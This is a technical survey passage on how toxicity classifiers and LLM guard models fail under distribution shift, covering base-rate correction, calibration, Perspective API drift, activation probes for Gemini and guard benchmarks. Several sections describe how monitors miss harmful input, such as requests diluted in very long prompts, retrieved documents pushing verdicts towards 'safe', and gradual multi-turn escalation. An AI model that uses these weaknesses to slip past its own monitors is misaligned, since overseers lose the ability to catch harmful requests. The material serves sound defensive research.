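Perspective API's agreement fell in every row, and two simpler causes can together explain this: the lower base rate of toxic text and the way texts were sampled for annotation. The sample was designed to include a fixed share of texts with high Perspective scores. As truly toxic texts became scarce, more of that share had to be false positives. BERT's agreement was affected less because its scores weren't used to choose the texts. The lower base rate is therefore the most likely main cause, and the sampling made its effect more visible.

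Selection may still have contributed in the retrained models, which were trained on documents selected using Perspective API. The share of flagged outputs containing the word "gay" rose from 4.1% to 30.2%. If the number of these outputs had stayed constant, flagged outputs overall would have had to become about seven times rarer to produce that rise. The published probabilities suggest they became only three or four times rarer, although this is a rough estimate that treats the 25 continuations as independent. The drop in flagged outputs therefore probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

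### Damage that average loss can hide

Retraining on filtered text also made the language model worse at predicting text by and about minority groups. Welbl and colleagues measured this by loss, the average negative log-probability per token. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors about equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but the retrained models did worse on sentences about actresses than on those about actors. Among ethnic groups, loss rose most on sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. Loss also rose more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in White-Aligned English.

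The output filter appeared far less harmful. Returning the best of four texts raised loss by at most 0.09 to 0.13 for every group. But Welbl and colleagues prove that loss per token can hardly register what an output filter does. Suppose the filter accepts every text, however badly it scores, with probability at least a, and redraws after each rejection. With p for the original model's probabilities and Z for the average acceptance rate, the filtered probability of a text is

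p(x) · (acceptance probability of x) / Z ≥ a · p(x),

because Z is at most 1. The negative log-probability of the whole text therefore rises by at most −log a. Spread over N tokens, the increase in loss is at most

−log(a) / N.

At a = 0.25 and 100 tokens, this is 0.014 nats per token.

If a classifier flags every text about an actress and a filter accepts a quarter of flagged texts, such texts could become up to four times rarer, yet the loss on them would rise by no more than 0.4%. Even if the filter accepted only one flagged text in 100 million, so that the subject practically disappeared from the output, the loss on a 100-token text would rise by at most 0.18. Strict retraining raised the loss on the least toxic web documents by about as much, 0.17. A large increase in loss for one group is therefore a sign of bias, but a small increase doesn't show that bias is absent. Measuring the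 share of each group's texts that the filter accepts would show the damage directly.

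## Base rates, thresholds and definitions that no longer fit

Sometimes a classifier still ranks toxic texts above harmless ones, but a given score no longer corresponds to the same probability of toxicity as it did in training. Adjusting the scores or the threshold can then be enough. If people now define toxicity differently, the ranking may be wrong too, and the developer needs new labels.

### Correcting scores for a new base rate

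Let b be the share of toxic texts in the training data and b′ the share in deployment. Written with odds, Bayes' rule is

p(toxic | x) / p(harmless | x) = [p(x | toxic) / p(x | harmless)] · [b / (1 − b)].

The first factor on the right is how much more typical the text is of toxic writing than of harmless writing. If only the base rate changes, this factor stays the same and the developer can replace the second:

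corrected odds = original odds · [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)].

Suppose a classifier learned from equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts, but 5% of a chatbot's replies are toxic. In the training data, a score of 0.5 means the odds that a text is toxic are 1. Adjusting for the chatbot's lower rate multiplies those odds by 0.05/0.95, which gives odds of 0.053, or a 5% probability that a reply with that score is toxic.

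| Score learned at a 50% base rate | Probability at a 5% base rate | Probability at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.70 | 11% | 2% |
| 0.90 | 32% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 16% |
| 0.99 | 84% | 50% |

Balanced training data are common. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) presents LLaDA-Guard, a guard model that compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" explain a text. Its score estimates the logarithm of the first factor above, and the conversion to a probability assumes that both classes are equally common. At a 5% base rate, a developer would add ln(0.05/0.95), or −2.94, to the score before converting it. According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), Perspective API's developers normalised its scores against a set that was half toxic and half non-toxic, which builds in a similar assumption.

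The correction leaves the ranking unchanged, so for a filter it does no more than a new threshold would. It does help with steering, which multiplies the language model's probabilities by the classifier's score. Suppose the language model gives two tokens the same probability, and a classifier trained on balanced data gives them toxicity scores of 0.5 and 0.1. Multiplying by the probability of being non-toxic makes the first token 0.56 times as likely as the second. After correction to a 5% base rate, the ratio is 0.96. The uncorrected classifier would push the model away from a lot of harmless wording.

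The formula is exact if the scores were originally calibrated and if toxic and harmless texts in deployment each resemble their counterparts in training. The second condition holds if a developer balanced the training data by resampling and deploys on text from the same source, but it probably fails if a new audience asks for villains' dialogue. Because base rates also differ between prompts, a score of 0.5 from a balanced classifier that reads only the reply can correspond to a 1% probability of toxicity for one prompt and 41% for another.

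### Estimating the new rate without labels

Let g be the share of deployment texts that the classifier flags, m its false-negative rate and f its false-positive rate. Then g = b′(1 − m) + (1 − b′)f, and solving for b′ gives

b′ = (g − f) / (1 − m − f).

If a classifier misses 10% of the texts that have the attribute, wrongly flags 3% of those that don't, and flags 37.8% of all texts, the estimated base rate is 40%. Another method estimates the base rate from the classifier's scores. The developer guesses a base rate, adjusts every score to match it, takes the average adjusted score as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing.

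Both methods assume that only the base rate has changed, and unlabelled data can't confirm that. Suppose 5% of texts are toxic throughout, but the classifier starts to miss 60% of them. It then flags 4.85% of all texts, and the formula puts the base rate at 2.1%. If the classifier instead starts to flag 30% of harmless texts, the formula puts it at 34%. Labelling 200 random texts would easily expose the second error, since about 10 would be toxic rather than the predicted 69.

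### One threshold on different sources

A fixed threshold can fail even when the base rate and the ranking stay the same. Suppose the log-odds of toxicity that a classifier assigns to forum comments are normally distributed, with a mean of −2 for harmless comments, a mean of 2 for toxic ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for each group. A threshold of zero gives false-positive and false-negative rates of 2.3%. On a gaming server where everybody swears, every text might score one unit higher. The same threshold then flags 16% of harmless messages and misses 0.1% of toxic ones. Raising it to 1 restores both rates to 2.3% on the server but would miss 16% of toxic comments on the forum, so the developer needs a separate threshold for each source.

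Results from Lek and colleagues show how much the threshold can matter. The table gives their F1 scores at the standard threshold of 0.5 and their AUPRC (area under the precision–recall curve), both multiplied by 100. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall, so it doesn't depend on a threshold.

| Guard model | Test data | AUPRC | F1 at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | SafeRLHF (replies) | 90.9 | 26.2 |
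| ShieldGemma 2B | XSTest (prompts) | 82.6 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | ToxicChat (prompts) | 90.5 | 69.0 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | ToxicChat (prompts) | 84.5 | 77.6 |

An AUPRC of 90.9 is mathematically possible only if some threshold gives an F1 of at least about 77, so the F1 of 26.2 on SafeRLHF is mostly due to the threshold. On ToxicChat, the threshold for OpenAI's moderation flag was also too high, and Qwen3Guard ranked prompts better than LLaDA-Guard but had a lower F1.

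Languages can also need different thresholds. Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding from 2021 that Perspective API scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. A filter with a threshold of 0.7 would catch only the English insult. A lower threshold for Hindi would help only if harmless Hindi text scored lower than the insult.

### How well guard models are calibrated

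In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine open guard models on 12 datasets. They calculated probabilities from the scores each model gives its possible answers, such as "safe" and "unsafe". Their version of ECE compares the model's confidence in its chosen label with how often that label is correct.

The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% on prompts, for WildGuard, and 11.4% on replies, for MD-Judge. Most models made many predictions with over 90% confidence and were wrong more often than that confidence implies. ECE also varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 5.0% on XSTest and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation set.

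Calibration also depended on which language model had written the reply. On replies to jailbreak prompts, the ECE of Llama Guard 2 ranged from 5.8% for text from Qwen to 39.4% for text from Zephyr. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on replies from a single model makes guards less robust. However, they say WildGuard was trained on replies from a more diverse set of models, and its ECE still ranged from 9.2% to 37.3%. Some of the spread may be noise, since each model wrote only part of the replies in one dataset. Even so, a developer who replaces a chatbot's language model shouldn't assume that the guard's probabilities will stay calibrated.

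Some guards are miscalibrated partly because they respond to the prompt when they should be classifying the reply. Liu and colleagues replaced replies with a blank space, which is harmless whatever the user asked. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank reply a 63% chance of being safe after safe prompts and 16% after unsafe ones, so its scores for identical replies will change if users become more hostile.

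Liu and colleagues tried three corrections that need no retraining. The table shows what they did to WildGuard's ECE on prompts, in per cent.

| Correction | OpenAI moderation set | ToxicChat | XSTest | HarmBench | Average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 19.8 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 14.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 32.4 | 19.1 | 4.2 | 8.2 | 14.0 |
| Contextual calibration | 58.7 | 39.0 | 25.5 | 0.1 | 24.1 |
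| Batch calibration | 33.6 | 23.8 | 3.8 | 30.6 | 21.3 |

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant T, which was fitted on XSTest. At T = 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91. This can reduce overconfidence, but a score of 0.5 always stays at 0.5, so temperature scaling can't correct for a new base rate.

Contextual calibration divides each label's probability by the probability that the guard gives it for an input without content, such as a space. WildGuard gives a space a 99.5% chance of being safe, so the method multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 0.995/0.005, or 199. The same correction would be right if the base rate of unsafe inputs rose from 0.5% to 50%. This correction suits HarmBench, whose prompts are harmful requests, but does great damage on datasets with many harmless prompts. WildGuard is an extreme case, but for each of the other five models tested on prompts, contextual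 calibration slightly lowered the average ECE.

Batch calibration divides the guard's predicted probability for each class by that class's average over the whole dataset. If every prompt is harmful and the guard gives each one a 95% chance of being unsafe, the unsafe probability is divided by 0.95 and the safe probability by 0.05. The two become equal, so every prediction turns into 50%. The method removes a true base rate as if it were a bias. Liu and colleagues also suspect that differences in the share of unsafe texts explain the method's poor results. They conclude that no single method fully solves the problem.

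Later guards are better calibrated on average. LLaDA-Guard has an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 8.75%, compared with 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, although these figures come from LLaDA-Guard's own developers. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training Llama Guard models to be robust to rewording cut their ECE on BeaverTails by 35–40%, but the 8-billion-parameter version still had an ECE of about 23%.

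Guards that reason before answering may be harder to adjust. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guards that judge both images and text. The label-only guard had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. The reasoning guard scored 99.8% of its inputs as zero or one, and its recall fell to about a tenth of its original value when the false-positive rate had to stay at 1%. The odds correction cannot adjust such scores, because odds of zero or infinity stay the same when multiplied.

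A low ECE on a benchmark also applies only at that benchmark's base rate, so even a well-calibrated guard may need the odds correction.

### What repair costs in coverage

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well such repairs work under controlled shifts. They studied classifiers that answer when their score clears a threshold and otherwise abstain, for instance by passing the case to a person. The developer sets a target precision, 90% in this study, then lowers the threshold step by step. At each step, a statistical test on labelled data checks whether precision still meets the target, and the developer stops at the first failure.

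The researchers ran their shift experiments on CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant rather than toxic texts. The classifier sorts these requests by what the user wants, and requests that match none of the available intents are out of scope. In one group of tests, the researchers changed the share of out-of-scope requests, which is a base-rate shift. In the other, they kept the requests the same but changed the correct labels for some that the classifier had confidently gotten right, so those answers became errors.

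| Change | Repair | Precision | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | none | 75.3% | not given |
| 30% of requests out of scope | reweighting with the exact rates | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | reweighting with estimated rates | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Changed labels, 5% severity | new labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Changed labels, 10% severity | new labels | no threshold passed | 0% |

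Exact reweighting gives each labelled example a weight that matches how common its class is in deployment. This restored precision, but the system then answered fewer than half the requests. With weights estimated by a classifier that distinguishes old requests from new ones, the system answered more requests but missed the 90% target.

Reweighting can't help when only the labels change, because each request is as common as before and every weight is therefore 1. Collecting new labels reveals the problem but may not solve it. The planted errors were among the system's most confident answers, so raising the confidence threshold does not remove them. At 10% severity, the system abstained on every request.

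The monitor was also slow to detect changes. It labelled 5% of traffic and looked for changes at 40 checkpoints, but it detected a label change of 2.5% severity within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. Priye and colleagues also built a moderation system on CivilComments data but did not test it under shift. The reasoning behind reweighting also applies to toxicity, but the losses there may differ in size.

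### Different definitions of toxicity

Toxicity datasets and hate speech datasets label related but different things. Toxicity covers any rude or unreasonable language, while hate speech attacks people for a protected characteristic such as religion. "You idiot" is toxic but not hate speech. A calmly worded argument for banning a religious group from voting is hate speech under many policies, but a classifier trained to detect rudeness may not flag it.

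Even within a single dataset, the published definition can differ from the one annotators used. Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions to annotators required only one of the two. The model therefore learned a broader category than the public definition describes.

Mismatched definitions can leave a classifier with no good threshold. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Gervais and colleagues, who compared Perspective API's scores for tweets from members of the US Congress with human labels for political incivility. The highest F1 at any threshold was 0.33. Flagging every tweet would give the same F1 if a fifth of the tweets were uncivil.

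Most other cross-dataset results are harder to interpret because the texts change along with the definition. In the tests by Lek and colleagues, WildGuard's F1 was 94.6 on XSTest's prompts and 72.6 on OpenAI's moderation set. The two datasets contain different kinds of prompts and follow different policies, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes to the gap. Separating the two effects would require labeling the same texts under both policies.

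In studies cited by Hartmann and colleagues, annotators' demographics and beliefs affected what they called toxic in borderline cases. Suppose 30% of one group and 70% of another would call a certain joke toxic, and a dataset uses the majority vote of three annotators. The joke would be labelled toxic 22% of the time if all three came from the first group and 78% if they came from the second. A classifier calibrated for one group's judgements can therefore be badly wrong about the other's.

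Hartmann and colleagues note that platforms have loosened their content rules since 2024, so a classifier trained on labels made under the old rules may now block text that the new rules allow. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take the policy as part of their instructions, so a developer can change the definition of a violation without retraining. But the definition then depends on the wording of those instructions, which developers may not record carefully. Regime-Conditional Verification, a newer method, fits the classifier to a particular deployer's policy.

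### When the classifier changes without notice

A classifier that runs as an online service can change while the texts and the policy stay the same. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured this for Perspective API, which Jigsaw retrained without announcing every update. In February 2023 they rescored the prompts in the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, which the dataset's creators had scored before September 2020. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Pozzobon and colleagues report a 49% drop, but their counts give 46%.

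Many of the largest changes look like corrections. The score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and scores for some misspelled or compound swear words rose sharply. The new version may well have been more accurate, but its scores can't be compared with the old ones. A language model evaluated in 2023 would look less toxic than one evaluated in 2020 even if both wrote the same text.

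This affected published rankings. The HELM benchmark, which had evaluated 37 language models, kept old scores as it added new models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs in April 2023, when HELM was only about six months old. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, which changed the ranks of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd after its share fell from 0.107 to 0.090.

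Research on controlled generation had the same problem. UDDIA, a detoxification method from 2022, was compared with other methods using figures from the earlier DExperts study. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored UDDIA's outputs, its average worst toxicity score among 25 continuations fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. They also rescored the other methods' outputs, and UDDIA then looked more toxic relative to most of them than in the published comparison. The fall in toxicity that DExperts achieved is still informative within that study, but its scores aren't meaningfully comparable with figures from 2026.

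Rescoring the outputs but not the prompts creates another error. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and the old toxic group includes about 10,000 prompts that the newer version scores as non-toxic. These milder prompts lower the group's average and make the language model look safer. Pozzobon and colleagues therefore recommend rescoring all the text in a comparison and recording the date.

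That option will end when Perspective shuts down. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts, but not to score new outputs. Hartmann and colleagues add that OpenAI's moderation model can also change while its name stays the same. A developer who stores a copy of an open-weight classifier avoids this problem, although its definitions and thresholds can still become outdated.

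### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration changes a classifier's scores without changing their order. It can correct for a changed base rate, an overconfident model or a source whose texts all score too high. Correcting for the base rate may need no labels, as long as the mix of texts within each class has stayed the same. Choosing a temperature or threshold for a new source needs labelled texts from that source, but usually far fewer than retraining does, because the developer sets only one or two numbers.

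A policy change always requires new labels, but it may not require retraining. When the homework service starts to count mild swearing as toxic, a lower threshold may be enough. If replies with mild swearing score between 0.2 and 0.4 and nearly all harmless replies score below 0.1, lowering the threshold to 0.2 enforces the new policy. If replies with mild swearing score the same as harmless ones, a threshold that catches 90% of them also rejects 90% of harmless replies, and the classifier needs retraining. A sample labelled under the new policy shows which case applies.

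Recalibration also can't recover information that the classifier never received. Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding that Perspective API scored only the first 501 characters of each text. An insult near the end of a long chatbot reply would not have affected the score, so changing the threshold would not have helped detect it.

The number of labels needed to verify a repaired threshold depends mostly on how close the true error rate is to the limit. Priye and colleagues calculate that if the true error rate is 5%, 179 answered cases give an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it is below 10%. Showing this separately for each of 50 groups takes 450 cases per group, or 13,407 per group if the true rate is 9%. By the same calculation, a filter whose leakage must stay below 1% needs roughly 1,900 accepted texts if its true leakage is 0.5%.

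## Language-model classifiers and internal probes on new kinds of input

Changing the threshold cannot help when the harmful part of an input barely affects the score, which can happen when inputs become much longer or arrive in a new format. The classifiers of 2025 and 2026 must handle million-token prompts, retrieved documents and records of software agents' actions. They are built on language models trained on a vast range of text, so they should cope better with unfamiliar inputs than older classifiers did.

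### How guard models and probes reach a verdict

A guard model receives a prompt that contains an instruction to classify, a written policy, a statement of what to judge (the user's message or the chatbot's reply, for example) and the text itself. It then writes a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". With z for the logits of these two words, its score is

e^z(unsafe) / [e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe)].

Pretraining might help because it exposes the guard to insults, threats and sarcasm in many kinds of text. It may also let the guard apply a rule in the policy without training on labelled examples of that rule. However, fine-tuning on one format can make the guard depend on that format.

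A probe doesn't need a second language model. It is a small classifier that uses the activations of the model already running. PPLM's single layer on top of GPT-2's hidden states was an early example. The simplest kind takes the activation vector x_j for each of the n tokens at one layer and computes

score = (1/n) · Σ w · x_j,

where w is a vector of learned weights. The language model computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no cost. The activations also reflect what each token means in its context, so a probe might recognise the same harmful request in different surroundings.

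### How long prompts hide a local signal

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) by training probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes judged users' prompts rather than the model's replies, so their error rates don't carry over directly to controlling generated text, but the main failure could affect any long text.

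Most of the probes were trained only on short prompts. The long test prompts were requests surrounded by code from public repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score 10, and all other tokens score 0. The average score is 2.5 in a prompt of 200 tokens and 0.0006 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. The second average is probably smaller than the ordinary differences in average score between codebases.

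An attention probe uses a weighted average instead:

score = Σ e^(q · y_j) · (v · y_j) / Σ e^(q · y_j).

Here y_j is the activation vector after a small neural network has transformed it, and q and v are learned vectors. The probe adds up several such averages, called heads. A weighting that works on short text can fail on long text. If each harmful token gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of any other token, the 50 harmful tokens have 98% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 0.8% in the long one.

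Kramár and colleagues tried several ways of keeping the signal:

- **Moving average.** This earlier method scores each token with a linear probe, takes a running average in which a token's weight halves with every step, and uses the highest value.
- **MultiMax.** This new design replaces each head's average with its maximum, so the score is Σ max(v_h · y_j), with the maximum taken over tokens and the sum over heads h.
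- **Rolling windows.** This design, also new, computes the attention-weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest.

The table compares them with ordinary probes and with Gemini models that received a classification prompt. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless prompts flagged |
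|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 8.2 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 75.4 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 3.3 |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30.5 | 3.3 |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 11.5 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.4 | 55.4 | 0.2 | 27.4 | 14.8 |
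| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 13.4 | 0.2 | 20.9 | 13.1 |

The two averaging probes missed most of the long attacks, as expected from the example. (The paper says in one place that attention probes flag too much long text, but its results show the opposite.) Taking a maximum avoids dilution but gives a long text more chances of a false alarm, as a streaming guard's frequent checks do. If each harmless token had a 1 in 10 million chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, the probe would wrongly flag 0.01% of 1,000-token prompts and 8.6% of 900,000-token prompts. Rolling windows reduce this risk because a single token has less influence.

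The rolling-window probe missed only 3.0% of long attacks although it was trained on short prompts. Adding long prompts to the training data of an ordinary attention probe worked about as well, but training then took 22 times as much compute. An automated search through roughly 2,500 probe designs also found designs that take maxima, the best of which performed about as well as the rolling-window probe.

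Broad pretraining did not fully protect the prompted language models. Flash-Lite missed more than half of the long attacks, though Flash did much better. Flash also had the lowest overall error of any single classifier, at 2.04%, although Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes, with an error of 2.50%, outperforms all the language models. The probes' clearest advantage is their cost, which is less than a ten-thousandth of a language model's. A combined system, in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes about 8% of prompts to Flash, had a lower error than either classifier alone, although the margins of error overlap. The study's findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini.

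### Conversations with several turns

Multi-turn conversations were harder, even though the training data included some. The rolling-window probe missed 26.3% of the harmful conversations. The moving-average probe missed only 5.4%, but it flagged three quarters of the harmless ones. Harmful intent emerges gradually in these conversations, so the classifier has to combine evidence from several turns.

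Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable architecture and diverse training data. Their main comparison varies the architecture much more than the data, but the one large change in data, adding long prompts, reduced the attention probe's miss rate from 87.9% to 1.3%. The multi-turn results suggest that including some examples of a format in the training data is not always enough.

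These results are less certain than the long-prompt ones. The conversations are synthetic, and the harmful ones imitate users who escalate deliberately, so ordinary conversations could be easier to classify. The harmless set appears to contain only 61 conversations, since every reported rate is a multiple of 1/61. The rolling-window probe's 11.5% would then be 7 of 61 conversations, consistent with a true rate from about 5% to 22%.

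### Retrieved documents in the context

Many chatbots search for relevant documents and add them to the user's request before the language model answers. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding harmless documents changes a guard's verdict. The researchers attached five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests and compared the verdicts with and without the passages. The guards were three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's open GPT-oss models prompted to act as guards.

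On average, 10.9% of the verdicts changed, and 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4's verdicts changed most often, at 24%, and 90% of those changes were for the worse, which raised its miss rate by about 19 percentage points. When the guards judged replies, adding the passages to the request changed 8.4% of verdicts even though the replies stayed the same. The researchers checked 150 of these changes by hand and judged 64% to be for the worse.

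A single passage already caused many of the changes, and further passages usually added few, so dilution is not the main explanation. On 1,569 harmless requests from two benchmarks that test whether language models refuse too much, about 14% of verdicts changed, and two thirds of those changes were corrections. The passages therefore tend to push verdicts towards "safe", which reduces over-blocking but increases misses. She and colleagues suggest that the guards may associate informational text with safe content. A lower threshold for requests with documents might recover some of the misses, but it could not correct the errors where the verdict moved towards "unsafe".

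Two simple remedies helped only a little. Making GPT-oss-120B reason for longer reduced the changes by about 0.5 percentage points for requests and 1.5 for replies. Telling the guards to ignore the documents reduced the changes in several cases, but for four of the five guards, a larger share of the remaining changes on requests was for the worse. Where possible, a developer can avoid the problem by giving the guard only the original request and the reply.

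### Agent traces and unfamiliar policies

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, and its trace records its steps, tool calls and results. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on agent traces from ATBench and on two benchmarks, PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, that require the guard to apply a policy supplied with the case. The table gives F1 scores multiplied by 100.

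| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B | 8.3 | 8.0 | 70.4 |
| AgentDoG, 4B | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard, 4B | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| DynaGuard, 4B | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |
| UniGuard, 0.6B | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard almost completely failed on the agent traces in ATBench, although the smaller Qwen3Guard scored 74.7 on ToxicChat's prompts. Both were trained to judge prompts and replies, whereas ATBench tests whether a model can recognize an unsafe sequence of actions. The failure is therefore due to the new task as well as the new text.

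The middling scores are harder to interpret, because a guard that flagged every trace would have an F1 of 66.7 if half of the traces were unsafe. A score of 66 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a guard can tell safe traces from unsafe ones.

The specialised guards also had an advantage on benchmarks linked to their own researchers. AgentDoG shares researchers with ATBench, PolicyGuard with PolicyGuardBench, and DynaGuard with DynaBench, and each had the best score of the specialised guards on its related benchmark. PolicyGuard's F1 fell from 87.6 on PolicyGuardBench to 7.1 on agent traces.

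To build UniGuard, Pham and colleagues took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and used a language model to rewrite each one as a conversation, an agent trace and a trace with several agents. They then fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard on the original cases and these synthetic versions, which raised its average F1 on the three benchmarks from 23.6 to 68.7. They don't claim that UniGuard can handle new tools or new kinds of harm.

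### Errors across thirteen datasets

*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three guards on 13 public datasets. Average accuracy was 58% for Granite Guardian 3.1, 68% for Qwen3Guard 8B and 69% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard. The guards missed 46% to 59% of the inputs they should have flagged and wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of the others.

These miss rates probably overstate the effect of ordinary shift. Four of the datasets consist of prompt injections, which are instructions planted in documents or other material to hijack a language model, and several others contain jailbreaks or attempts to extract information. A guard trained to find harmful content may never have learned to recognise planted instructions. Only two datasets consist of plainly harmful requests, and one consists of ordinary harmless requests.

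Faulkner and colleagues then trained or prompted a second model to predict whether each verdict was correct. They tested it on each of 13 datasets in turn, using examples from the other 12. With ten examples in its prompt, GPT-5.4 was right about 84% of Granite Guardian's verdicts, while assuming that every verdict was correct would have been right 58% of the time. Predicting that a yes-or-no verdict is wrong amounts to giving the opposite verdict, so GPT-5.4 was in effect a second, better classifier.

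The gains were less consistent for stronger guards. The best version for Qwen3Guard raised average accuracy by 11 percentage points but improved accuracy on only 6 of the 13 datasets. A model that used text embeddings and needed less computation added 14 points for Granite Guardian, 3 for Qwen3Guard and 1 for GPT-OSS-Safeguard. The held-out datasets were also more familiar than they might seem, because when one prompt-injection dataset was left out, three others remained in the training data.

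### Steering vectors that worked on other datasets

There is more favourable evidence from steering with activations. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, change the output of selected attention heads, the parts of a language model that combine information from different tokens. For each head, they compute a steering vector from pairs of toxic and non-toxic versions of the same sentence:

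v = average of (activation for the non-toxic version − activation for the toxic version).

While the model writes, the program adds α · σ · v to the head's output, where σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along the direction v and α sets the strength. The researchers choose heads by estimating how far each head's activation is both necessary and sufficient for the toxicity label. No classifier scores the text during writing, but the vectors come from labelled examples, so they could also fail on new kinds of text.

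Wang and colleagues tested this by computing vectors on ToxiGen and using them on prompts from two other datasets, Implicit Hate and ParaDetox. The table shows average toxicity scores. Within each row, both kinds of vector use the same number of heads and the same strength.

| Model and test data | No steering | Vectors from the test dataset | Vectors from ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Implicit Hate | 0.299 | 0.214 | 0.216 |
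| Llama 3 8B, ParaDetox | 0.475 | 0.364 | 0.363 |
| Mistral 7B, Implicit Hate | 0.236 | 0.179 | 0.183 |
| Mistral 7B, ParaDetox | 0.310 | 0.248 | 0.280 |

The ToxiGen vectors achieved more than 90% of the reduction that vectors from the test dataset did in the first three rows, and about half in the last row.

However, the shift to Implicit Hate was smaller than it appears, because Wang and colleagues had used Vicuna-13B to generate the paraphrases in both the ToxiGen and Implicit Hate pairs. ParaDetox is a harder test because humans wrote its non-toxic versions.

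The scores also came from the comment classifier Detoxify, which can misjudge machine-written text. The only human raters were two of the paper's authors, who rated outputs for just 60 prompts without knowing which method had produced each output. On Llama 3, steering lowered the share they judged toxic from 24.0% to 18.4%, a difference of about three outputs in 60. They rated outputs from the main experiment, so no human ratings confirm that the transferred vectors reduced toxicity.

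### Scale, written policies or varied data

Model size alone explains little of the improvement on new formats. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard did no better than the 0.6-billion version on agent traces and only slightly better on PolicyGuardBench, although it scored 14 points higher on DynaBench. Larger versions of UniGuard performed only slightly better than smaller ones. Size seems to help more with subtle meaning in a familiar format, as Sabadin and colleagues found for implicit hate.

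Accepting a written policy also doesn't ensure that a classifier can follow it. Llama Guard 3 takes its policy from the prompt but scored 13.2 on DynaBench, compared with 76.9 for GPT-5.2. The two models differ in size, training data and much else, so this comparison cannot show why GPT-5.2 did better. When Pham and colleagues added examples with explicit policies to UniGuard's training data, its performance improved mainly on PolicyGuardBench. To follow an unfamiliar policy, a classifier therefore seems to need training on examples with explicit policies as well as the policy in its prompt.

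The evidence for varied data is stronger, because UniGuard's developers changed one part of the training at a time. Ordinary fine-tuning on the rewritten cases raised average F1 from 23.6 to 55.7, about 70% of the total gain. This version also had a new classification layer, which may have contributed. F1 rose to 69.2 with an added loss that makes the internal representations of different versions of the same case more alike. A third loss mainly improved calibration. Agent traces were an especially important training format, so the model did well on ATBench partly because it was trained on similar material.

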